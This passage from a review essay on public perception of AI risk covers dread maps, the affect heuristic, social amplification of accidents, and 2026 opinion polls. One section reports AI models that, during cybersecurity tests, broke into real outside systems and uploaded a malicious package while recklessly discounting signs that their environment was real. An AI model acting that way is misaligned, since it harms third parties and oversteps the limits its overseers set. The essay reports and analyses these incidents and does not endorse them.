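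AI's low overall risk score is harder to explain, since malware scored only 0.34 higher than AI on dread but 2.33 higher on risk. One likely reason is that the list mixed harms with activities. Malware and identity theft are harmful by definition, so their risk ratings reflect how bad they are. Using a chatbot and browsing the internet, which usually do no harm, received the lowest risk scores, followed by sharing information on social media, another activity. Participants also disagreed most about generative AI's risk, with a standard deviation of 1.55 compared with 0.84 for malware.

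The study's definition of generative AI gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DALL·E as examples. The scores therefore apply to chatbots and image generators, not to hiring software, self-driving cars or systems that escape human control. All the participants were employed Italian speakers, and the list included no hazard like nuclear power to compare the dread score with. An IT company funded the research and employed one of the authors, though the authors state that the company had no part in the design or analysis.

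The Basel Risk Norms, a collection of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, could provide that comparison because it includes both "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear energy". However, the article by Hussain and colleagues describes the collection as a whole and prints no ratings for either. They finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and their participants rated short phrases without definitions. AI's scores would be a useful record of what people thought before they had chatbots, but a poor guide to current opinion.

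### Four profiles, and IT staff compared with others

Averages can hide groups of people who see a hazard differently. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) argues that research on attitudes to AI almost always looks at how one variable relates to another, and so misses groups that combine their concerns in different ways. Carbone and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering participants on their dread and unknown risk scores for each of the seven hazards, 14 scores in all. They settled on four groups.

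| Profile | People | Share in IT | AI dread | AI unknown | Self-rated expertise (1 to 7) | Optimism (−2 to 2) | Precautions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant Realists | 37 | 78% | 4.67 | 4.07 | 4.89 | −1.11 | 4.13 |
| Under-concerned Optimists | 97 | 57% | 4.12 | 4.42 | 4.60 | −1.00 | 4.02 |
| Anxious & Uncertain | 76 | 46% | 4.95 | 4.79 | 4.12 | −0.75 | 3.84 |
| Concerned Bystanders | 90 | 41% | 4.10 | 4.52 | 3.81 | −0.67 | 3.53 |

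Expertise here means cybersecurity expertise. On the optimism scale, a negative score means that people think themselves less at risk than others.

All four groups rated generative AI as the least known of the seven hazards, and their ratings differed less for AI than for familiar crimes. The most and least confident groups were 1.57 points apart on the unknown score for stolen login details, while the widest gap between any two groups for AI was 0.72. Knowing about cybersecurity seems to make phishing and password theft feel well understood, but it seems to have much less of this effect for AI.

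The group names should not be taken too seriously. Only two of the 14 scores concerned AI, so the profiles mostly describe attitudes to cybercrime. The Concerned Bystanders dreaded AI no more than the Under-concerned Optimists did (4.10 and 4.12). The groups also overlap heavily. The average silhouette width, which compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the next one, was 0.103 on a scale from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means that many people could almost as easily belong to the neighbouring group. Carbone and colleagues call this "adequate separation", which is generous. They also set aside 30% of the participants and assigned each to the nearest group, but this is weak evidence for the grouping because everyone has a nearest group. The results look more like a continuous range of opinion divided into four parts than four distinct kinds of people.

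The comparison between IT staff and other workers does not depend on the clustering. IT staff rated their own cybersecurity expertise higher (4.85 against 3.70) and showed stronger optimism bias (−1.12 against −0.56). The optimism question asked them to compare themselves with people of the same age and level of IT expertise, so knowing more than the average person would not justify their answers. Yet they reported taking more precautions, such as checking where a link leads before clicking on it (4.03 against 3.63).

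In Carbone and colleagues' data, people who felt safer appear to have reported slightly more precautions, although the researchers report that optimism bias predicted slightly weaker ones and suggest that confidence may turn into a subtle form of complacency. Lower scores on their scale mean more optimism, so the regression coefficient of −0.15 links optimism to more precautions, unless the researchers reversed the scale. The comparisons between the four groups and between IT and other staff show the same pattern. Perhaps people felt safer because they were more careful.

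Both measures covered cybersecurity threats in general rather than AI, and the precautions were self-reported on a short scale of modest reliability. The researchers did not publish separate AI ratings for IT staff and other workers. The study therefore does not show whether people who work with computers dread AI less than others do.

### Control by whom?

Lack of control is part of dread risk, but the 1978 scale covered only control by the people exposed to a hazard. The Basel version does the same; its wording is whether a risk is controllable "for the individual exposed to the risk". Carbone and colleagues asked whether the harmful effects were controllable, without specifying by whom.

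People have a good deal of control when they use a chatbot and very little when an employer's software screens their job application. The classic question captures this difference but not whether anyone else could prevent the harm. The company that built the software could test it, restrict its use or withdraw it, and a court or regulator could forbid employers to use it.

A system that acts on its own raises the further question of whether anyone could notice a problem and stop the system in time. An AI system that escaped human control might work around its makers' attempts to correct it. A dam or a chemical plant can also get out of control, but it does not adapt to its operators' efforts to regain control. Someone could reasonably think that companies control today's chatbots well but that nobody would control a much more capable system.

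On the classic scale, biased hiring software and an AI system that nobody can stop could receive the same score, because the person exposed can do little about either. They need very different responses, since the law can deal with the first, but there may be nothing anyone can do about the second. A survey could distinguish them by asking separately whether the person exposed could avoid the harm, whether the developer could prevent it, whether government could, and whether anyone could stop the system once it was running.

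Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, provide some evidence that people care about the role left to humans. They surveyed 891 people in Germany in autumn 2019 and assigned each at random to one of three settings: bank loans, job recruitment or medical treatment. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how threatening it would be for AI to perform each of four functions: recognising something, such as a disease; predicting how it would develop; recommending an action; and deciding on the action. The table gives the average rating across the three questions on each function.

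| Function | Loans | Recruitment | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | 3.09 | 3.17 | 1.92 |
| Predict | 2.77 | 3.69 | 2.27 |
| Recommend | 3.10 | 3.24 | 2.35 |
| Decide | 4.03 | 4.34 | 3.83 |

Respondents found AI most threatening in every setting when it made the decision. Threat ratings were higher than for AI that only recommended by 0.9 points for loans, 1.1 for recruitment and 1.5 for medical treatment. When AI decides, no human makes the final choice. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that people object to this loss of human autonomy, but they did not test the explanation. It would fit people wanting either the patient or the doctor to have control. The sample was also not representative, since 82% had the highest German school-leaving certificate.

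The scale from Kieslich and colleagues measures perceived threat, not dread. They treat threat as something people assess before they feel any fear, and they asked about fear separately. Higher threat ratings went with more fear, but the effect was small.

Feeling in control of a technology can make it seem mainly a danger to other people. In 1999 Sjöberg surveyed a representative sample of Swedes, with a 65.7% response rate, about the risks of information technology, such as computer viruses and credit card fraud. They rated these risks as considerably greater for others than for themselves. He had previously found gaps that large mainly for smoking, drinking and similar habits, while for most technologies the two ratings were close. He argued that computer users feel in charge, "however illusory that perception may be", and would therefore demand less protection from these risks than from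 nuclear power or genetic engineering.

The Italian workers' optimism 26 years later fits his account. It may well extend to people who use chatbots, since they choose when to use them and what to ask. It is less likely to extend to surveillance or hiring software, which the people affected do not operate.

Sjöberg also thought that people tolerate a risky technology when they see no substitute for it. In December 1864, a few weeks after the main railway between Stockholm and Malmö opened, a freight train hit a standing passenger train at Sandsjö and killed seven people. Newspapers covered the accident for months, but he found no demands to close the railways. After the accidents at Harrisburg and Chernobyl, many Swedes wanted to phase out nuclear power. He suggested that travellers in 1864 had no good alternative to the train, while many people in the 1980s believed there were other ways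 to make electricity. One historical comparison is weak evidence, but in two surveys he found that a technology's replaceability affected attitudes, though less than its risk or benefit. His respondents thought information technology was hard to replace and genetic engineering was easy to do without. The standard scales do not cover replaceability, which for AI probably varies by use. Employers, for example, hired people long before they had software to do it.

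### What happens when "AI" is split into applications

Ratings of AI vary widely with the application researchers name. In one experiment, Castelo and Ward asked 502 people how risky it would be to rely on AI either to drive a car or to recommend music. On a scale from 0 to 100, driving scored 63.7 and music 21.1.

Naming the application also changed who appeared worried. In a survey of 400 people, more socially conservative people saw more risk in AI that drives cars or diagnoses disease. The link was weaker and not statistically significant when the question was about AI "in general". Castelo and Ward suspect that the general question makes people think of trivial uses as well as serious ones. A survey that asks only about "AI" may therefore miss differences between groups.

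A question about "AI" in general can also show changes of opinion that never happened. Suppose that everyone rates AI drivers 64 and AI music recommendations 21, and answers the general question with whichever comes to mind. If 30% think of cars, the average is 34. If news about self-driving cars raises that share to 60%, the average rises to 47, although nobody has changed their mind about either use. People's ideas of AI do vary a good deal. Kieslich and colleagues cite a British survey in which a quarter of respondents confused AI with robots.

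Scores in the German survey also varied by setting. AI that recognises diseases scored 1.92, while AI that recognises suitable applicants scored 3.17. The settings differed less when AI made the decision, with scores from 3.83 to 4.34. AI that makes decisions may trouble people almost regardless of the setting, although scores so close to the top of a five-point scale leave little room for differences.

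In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of applications than the German survey. They asked 399 people in Britain and the United States about the social risk and social value of 25 uses of AI, which they sorted into six clusters. But the results are hard to believe. In the published figures, chatbots for political propaganda have the highest social value of any cluster (3.90 out of 5) and the lowest risk (1.67). Assisted surgery, medical diagnosis and drug combination form the riskiest cluster, and automatic translation and speech-to-text software score higher for risk than for value. Gabbiadini and colleagues attribute the propaganda result to people's limited understanding of AI. A simpler explanation is a swap of the labels for risk and value, because almost every odd result makes sense if the two are exchanged.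 Until someone checks the original data, the study can't reliably show which uses of AI people fear.

Splitting a broad category into specific hazards can put them in different places on the map, as nuclear hazards show. *How Do Disaster Relief Nurses in Japan Perceive and Respond to Risks?* mapped 15 hazards by dread and unknown risk. The nurses' ratings put a reactor accident at 0.32 for dread and 0.59 for unknown risk. Radioactive contamination (0.15 and 0.52), radiation exposure (0.11 and 0.43) and nuclear war (0.33 and 0.68) were close by. An X-ray test was in the opposite corner, at −1.38 and −1.58, about 15 times as far from the reactor accident as contamination was. Slovic's 1987 map also put reactor accidents and radioactive waste in the same quarter.

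Splitting nuclear power into its accidents and its waste changes little because people see them as parts of one danger, whereas splitting "radiation" changes a great deal because it separates a familiar medical test from a disaster. The gap between AI that recommends music and AI that drives a car suggests that "AI" is more like "radiation", or like the chemicals scattered across the 1987 map. Carbone's single point for generative AI would then be one location among many, probably some distance from AI that drives cars or makes medical decisions.

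The distance between these uses on the two axes is still unknown, because the comparisons between applications measured risk, threat or value, and the Italian study rated only generative AI. Their positions may also change. In 1987, genetic engineering was next to nuclear power in the high-dread, high-unknown quarter, but the Japanese nurses placed it far from nuclear power and below zero on both axes. The nurses differed from the earlier American participants in country, occupation and the list of hazards they rated, so this does not prove that opinion softened with time.

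## How feelings, benefits and news of accidents change perceived risk

The map of dread and unknown risk describes how people see a hazard's dangers. How dangerous people think a technology is also relates to what benefits they think it has and whether they like it. News of an accident can change their judgment too, sometimes far more than the number of victims would suggest.

### The affect heuristic

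The riskier people judge something to be, the less benefit they often see in it. They tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives high for risk and low for benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays low for risk and high for benefit. Among the activities people pursue, though, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. Societies tend to ban or abandon dangerous activities that do nobody any good, so those that survive usually have some benefit.

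*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) linked perceived risk and benefit to a person's overall evaluation of each hazard. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge a technology's risks and benefits by consulting their overall feeling about it, because this is easier than weighing its pros and cons. "Affect" is the psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental short cut. On this account, a good feeling about a technology lowers the risk rating and raises the benefit rating.

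Another possible explanation for the 1994 ratings does not involve feelings. When asked about the benefit of nuclear power, people may subtract its dangers and report what is left, and when asked about its risk, they may subtract its benefits. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish between the explanations.

In the first study, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants, for risk and for benefit to Australian society. About half of them had 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. Time pressure strengthened the link between the two ratings, though it should have weakened it if people were deliberately weighing good against bad. The correlation between risk and benefit across people, averaged over the items, was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic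 drinks, the two figures were −0.71 and 0.07.

This evidence is suggestive but not very firm. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation within each person's own ratings, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The time pressure was also mild, since the hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per item and the others about 5.5.

In the second experiment, 219 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for risk and benefit. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each text covered either risk or benefit but not both, and each student read texts of only one kind. For example, the low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record, its on-site federal inspectors and the absence of harm to health from the accident at Three Mile Island. After reading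 it, students lowered their average risk rating for nuclear power from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text did not mention electricity supply or fuel imports.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table compares the two experiments.

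| The text described | If one feeling drives both ratings | Result in 2000 | Result in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit rating falls | Fell for all three technologies | Fell |
| Low risk | Benefit rating rises | Rose for all three | Rose |
| High benefit | Risk rating falls | Fell for all three | Fell |
| Low benefit | Risk rating rises | Rose for natural gas only | No change |

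Three of the four predictions held in both experiments, but the fourth failed in the larger one. Telling people that a technology is less useful than they thought does not seem to make them think it more dangerous, although it should if a single feeling produced their ratings of both usefulness and danger.

The effect also varied a good deal between individuals. In the 2000 experiment, the texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved the opposite way in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved the same way in 23%.

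Neither experiment measured the students' feelings, so Efendic and colleagues treat the link between risk and benefit as established but the role of feeling as unproven. They also cite an experiment that changed feelings more directly, in which people who saw photographs of houses in flooded regions later gave higher ratings of risk. The affect heuristic plausibly explains why the ratings move together, but there may be other explanations.

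### What Germans think of 71 futures with AI

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) looked for the same link in opinions about AI. They surveyed 1,100 members of an online panel who resembled the German population in age, gender, education and employment. Each participant judged 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do or be in ten years.

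For each statement, participants marked on six-point scales whether they expected it to happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether they saw it as positive or negative overall, which the researchers call "value". The researchers converted the averages to a scale from −100 to 100. A fifth question, about harm to society, produced almost the same ranking as personal risk (a correlation of 0.93), so they left it out. The table shows some of the extremes and other revealing cases.

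| In ten years, AI … | Expected | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 25 | 58 | −30 | −46 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| decides about our death | −33 | 51 | −43 | −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
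| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | 34 | −6 | 26 | 18 |
| creates valuable works of art | 15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| is humorous | −18 | −23 | −7 | 10 |

The average statement scored 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for value, and only 16 of the 71 scored above zero for value. Statements rated as riskier tended to be rated as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.52. People who saw more risk in the statements they read also tended to see less benefit in them, with a correlation of −0.64.

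Benefit and risk ratings both predicted value, benefit somewhat more strongly. In a regression, the standardised weights were about 0.7 for benefit and −0.5 for risk, and together they explained 96% of the variation in value between statements. That figure is so high partly because averaging over many people removes most of the noise, and partly because asking whether something is useful is much like asking whether it is positive. Whether people expected a scenario to happen had almost no bearing on whether they liked it (0.05).

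Some statements broke the pattern. Participants thought that AI-made art was safe but useless, and that self-driving cars were fairly risky but fairly useful. So people can judge risk and usefulness separately, at least when the technology is concrete.

Participants gave "destroys humanity" a lower risk score than AI making decisions about hiring, and they rated it less useless than AI making art. They can hardly have meant this literally. Perhaps they gave it a low risk score because they thought it unlikely, or perhaps they reacted quickly to the words without picturing the event. They had to give 75 ratings, and the median time for the whole survey was under ten minutes, so most spent little time on each one. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the survey captures such heuristic evaluations instead of careful assessments. It is therefore useful for studying the affect heuristic, but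 it doesn't reliably show how people would rank extinction against hiring software if they thought it over.

Personal characteristics mattered less than the scenario. Older people saw more risk and less benefit, while people who felt better prepared to use AI saw less risk and more benefit. But age, gender and two measures of readiness for new technology and AI together explained only 6% of the variation in perceived risk and 10% in perceived benefit.

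### Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), the same team put the 71 statements to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. The team recruited respondents through their own social networks, and most respondents were young and well educated.

| Average rating (−100 to 100) | China | Germany | Germany, survey of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 12 | 22 | 13 |
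| Risk | 4 | 18 | 35 |
| Benefit | 22 | 7 | −5 |
| Value | 20 | −12 | −20 |

The Chinese participants saw less risk, more benefit and much more value than the German participants. The last column shows how far to trust these differences. The two German samples differ by 16 points on risk, slightly more than the 15 points between the German and Chinese participants, so a difference of that size can come from recruiting friends and colleagues instead of a cross-section of the country. The 32-point gap in value is harder to attribute to recruitment, because the two German samples differ by only 8 points on value.

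Brauner and colleagues also reported that the Chinese participants gave risk and benefit about equal weight in judging value (−0.46 and 0.48), while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk (0.72 and −0.34). In the larger German survey, however, the weight on risk was −0.49, close to the Chinese figure, so the national difference may not hold in a better sample.

The ratings of single statements are too unreliable to use. Because each person rated only 15 statements, each statement received only about a dozen ratings from each country. All the Germans who rated "AI knows my secrets" gave it the lowest possible value, while the Chinese average was slightly positive. Different attitudes to privacy might explain that gap, but the same Germans scored "AI increases social justice" at 83 for risk, against 28 in the survey of 1,100.

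### Why a correlation does not show that feeling comes first

Brauner and colleagues describe the inverse link between risk and benefit as a cognitive bias, in which people play down a technology's benefits because it seems risky. Their data do not show this, nor do any ratings collected only once.

Part of the link between perceived risk and benefit comes from the wording of the statements. "Is misused by criminals" describes a harm and "improves our health" describes a good, so even an unbiased person would rate the first high in risk and low in benefit, and the second the opposite. A list with many statements of both kinds will therefore produce a negative correlation. The correlation across people has a similar weakness, because each person saw a different random 15 statements. Someone who drew more statements about harms would report more risk and less benefit than someone who drew more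 about benefits, even if both felt the same about AI.

A little of the subtraction that Finucane and colleagues worried about could also produce the negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit, without any influence from feelings. Suppose that people's beliefs about risk (R) and benefit (B) are unrelated across scenarios and that each has a variance of 1. If people subtract 0.3 times the benefit when they rate risk, and 0.3 times the risk when they rate benefit, their ratings are R − 0.3B and B − 0.3R. The covariance between the ratings is −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6, and each has a variance of 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. The correlation is −0.6/1.09, or −0.55, which is about what the German survey found.

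Even where feeling is involved, it may result from people's judgments about AI, as Sjöberg argued about dread. Or another factor, such as distrust of the companies that make AI, may lead people to rate its benefits lower, rate its risks higher and dislike it more.

The 2000 experiment and its replication provide stronger evidence because the researchers changed what people read and could see which ratings moved. None of the studies described here includes such an experiment on AI, though it would be easy to do. Researchers could give one group a text about AI's safety record, another a text about its usefulness, and a third nothing about AI, then ask all three how they feel about AI and how they rate it. Without such a test, the German results are consistent with the affect heuristic but do not confirm it.

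### What an accident signals

Accidents can also change perceived risk. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radioactivity it released probably killed nobody. Yet Kasperson, Renn and colleagues pointed out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that few accidents in American history had cost society so much. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors around the world and more public opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

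A technical risk estimate would give this accident almost no weight. Kasperson and colleagues explain the reaction partly by the accident's signal value, an idea they took from *Perception of risk*. Signal value is what people think an accident reveals about the chance of similar or worse ones. A train wreck may kill many people without changing anyone's opinion of trains, because people know how trains go wrong. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm people much more if they conclude that those in charge do not understand the technology or cannot control it.

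Events other than accidents can also be signals. Kasperson and colleagues list several, along with the messages people may draw from them. If officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may infer that managers are hiding the danger. If scientists quarrel over a study, people may infer that nobody understands the hazard. Even truthful reassurance can raise alarm, because if regulators announce that a contaminant in the water poses a very low risk compared with others, people may infer that the regulators do not care about those who will be harmed.

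Social amplification is the process by which such signals grow or fade as they pass through society. Scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends each pass on some of what they hear, drop the rest and add their own interpretation. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, the news carried a report that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days. People then act on what they have heard, by protesting, selling their houses or avoiding a product, and the consequences become news in turn. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, worldwide sales fell by more than 25%, including sales by rival French producers.

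The response to an accident can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor. People can also pay too little attention to a danger. Kasperson and colleagues cite radon gas in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt as well-documented dangers that drew little public interest.

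Kasperson and colleagues also write that there is no such thing as "true" risk as opposed to a socially distorted one. This conflicts with their own examples, because saying that people underestimate radon assumes there is a true risk to underestimate. A more serious limitation is that the framework is hard to test. If the public is alarmed, one can say that society amplified the risk, and if it is calm, that society attenuated it. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this, calling their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaving it to later research to determine whether a full theory could predict public reactions.

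### Before and after Chernobyl

Researchers rarely have a survey from just before an accident, but by luck Timothy McDaniels had one from the month of the Chernobyl explosion. McDaniels (1988), *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, reports that 22 mid-career graduate students in Pittsburgh rated nuclear power and nine other hazards early in April 1986. The reactor exploded later that month. In late May, McDaniels gave the same rating scales to 19 other students on the same programme and to 36 other adults in the city.

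| Rating of nuclear power (1 to 7) | Before: 22 students | After: 19 students | After: all 55 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 5.36 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Severity (7 = certain to be fatal) | 5.52 | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| Known to those exposed (7 = not known) | 4.86 | 4.21 | 4.78 |
| Control | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.49 |
| Overall risk | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.92 |

Dread rose after Chernobyl, but so did the belief that people might survive a reactor accident. McDaniels suggests that belief rose because, by late May, the news had reported fewer deaths than people had imagined such a disaster would cause. On maps made from averaged ratings, dread and severity belong to the same factor, but Chernobyl appears to have pushed them in opposite directions. The fact that some hazards score high on both therefore doesn't show that the two rise and fall together over time.

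The evidence is weak. Different people gave ratings before and after Chernobyl, and only the difference in dread came close to statistical significance, with p-values of 0.06 for the students and 0.05 for the full sample. After weeks of television coverage, participants may also have been rating the public's dread instead of their own. Ratings of overall risk rose slightly among the students and fell slightly in the full sample, which suggests no clear change. McDaniels thought that Chernobyl might mainly have reinforced existing opinions. Nuclear power already scored high for dread before the accident, so the score had little room to rise.

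### The AI break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents with the features that should give an event high signal value. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. News outlets reported similar incidents at Meta and Google (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

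Human hackers often break into companies, and most break-ins don't change people's opinion of computers. By Kasperson and colleagues' reasoning, these incidents should matter more because the system was unfamiliar and the tests were supposed to be contained. An outsider would naturally conclude that the people in charge are not in control. In Brauner and colleagues' survey of 1,100 Germans, 45% chose human control and supervision as the main aim of AI governance, while 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer.

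But people could read the disclosures in more than one way. A wrongly connected test is an ordinary human error that a company can fix, like a signalman's mistake on a railway. Anthropic also judged that its models had behaved badly, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. People who give that finding more weight will see a problem with the technology itself. The company's openness could also reassure people or make them wonder what other companies have not reported. If the affect heuristic is right, people's existing feelings about AI will influence which reading they choose.

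No published survey appears to have asked comparable groups the same questions shortly before and shortly after the disclosures, so the incidents' effect on public opinion is unmeasured. Polls from later in the year cannot measure it, because a single poll cannot show a change and many other things happened in AI during the same months. The disclosures also came out over several weeks, so no single date separates before from after, as 26 April 1986 does for Chernobyl. The effect is hard to guess, since people in McDaniels's survey rated a nuclear accident as less certain to be fatal after Chernobyl, which would have been hard to predict.

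### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Kasperson and colleagues thought that repeated news stories draw attention towards some risks and away from competing ones. Some critics make this argument about AI, fearing that dramatic talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how headlines affect people's worries about AI in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarised the results in 2025. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or potential benefits. The catastrophic headlines were enough to make people more worried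 about catastrophe. But concern about present problems persisted, and whichever headlines they read, people remained much more worried about biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity.

This is better evidence than the German survey, because the researchers controlled what people read. It also fits that survey's results, in which respondents rated misuse by criminals and AI supervising private life as much riskier than the destruction of humanity. The finding counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that more of one kind must mean less of another.

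The experiment does not settle every version of the critics' argument. Reading a few headlines online is much less exposure than years of news coverage. Newspaper space and legislators' time are also limited in a way that an individual's concern may not be. If a parliament spends a day on a hearing about extinction, it has one day fewer for a hearing on hiring software, even if voters care about both.

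## What opinion polls about AI risk measure

To answer a poll question, people have to decide what it means, think of something relevant, form a judgment and match it to one of the available answers, usually within a few seconds. Few people have a settled opinion about whether AI could end humanity, so small changes to the question can shift the results a lot.

### How the question shapes the answer

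The meaning of "AI" can change even when the rest of a question stays the same. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that when Pew introduced the question in 2021, it included a short definition of AI that gave recognising speech and pictures as examples. About two people were then more concerned for every one who was more excited, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Some of that shift may reflect a change in what people picture when they hear "AI", since few had used a chatbot in 2021.

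Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In June 2026, 37% of Pew's respondents chose the middle answer and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 34% expected more good.

A "not sure" option can also draw answers away from one side more than the other. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "about the right pace", 2% for "too slowly" and 16% for "not sure". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which nearly everyone picked one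 of the three substantive answers. Almost the same share said too fast (64%), but more people said the pace was about right or too slow. Unless opinion shifted between the polls, unsure people seem to lean towards "about right" when they have to choose.

A fixed list makes people consider dangers they would not have thought of, and leaves out any that did not occur to the pollster. An open question, which people answer in their own words, shows what is already on their minds, but people may care about a danger they forget to mention. Quinnipiac asked respondents whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Only 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Yet in the same poll 25% said they were not concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so a "neither" option would probably have attracted far more than 2%.

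Questions about worry and questions about probability measure different things. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe may reasonably be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. The verb in the question also matters. When Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival, 73% were concerned. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 41% were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". AI is a technology, so the 41% should include anyone who fears that AI will end humanity. The wording probably explains much of the gap, though the two pollsters also recruit people differently.

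Polls that ask for a percentage can distort beliefs about small risks, because most people answer in whole numbers. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 has to choose between 0 and 1%, and 1% is 100 times what they believe. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 believe one in 10,000 and the other ten believe 10%. The average belief is about 1%. If the 90 all write 1%, the average rises to 1.9% and the median from 0.01% to 1%. Letting people answer "one in" any number avoids the rounding, but they then have to compare odds such as one in 10,000 and one in a million, which few people do in daily life. The format may also affect how large a risk feels, because one in 100 is easier to picture as a real case than 1%.

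Finally, poll results depend on who answers. Roser included only surveys of people chosen at random from telephone numbers or postal addresses, and left out polls of online panels that anyone can join. He cites one such online poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov also uses a panel that people join themselves, and weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population. Its polls are more useful for following changes over time than for measuring the exact level of concern.

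### American opinion in late 2026

The table gives the main American results, all from samples recruited at random.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slow or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026, adults nationwide | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
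| Quinnipiac, same poll | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | More harm 53%, more good 34% |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited or more concerned? | More concerned 52%, equally both 37%, more excited 9% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | Extremely bad 17%, extremely good 2% |

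The Ipsos row shows only the two ends of the scale, as Roser gives them. He also compared surveys by Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and in all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. That agreement is more informative than any single percentage, because the pollsters used different questions and answer options, and Quinnipiac phoned people instead of using an online panel.

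The polls therefore show the direction of public opinion but not the reasons for it. Someone who answers "too fast" could be afraid of losing a job, of faked videos, of rising electricity bills or of a system that nobody can stop. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it, and were optimistic about its contribution to science.

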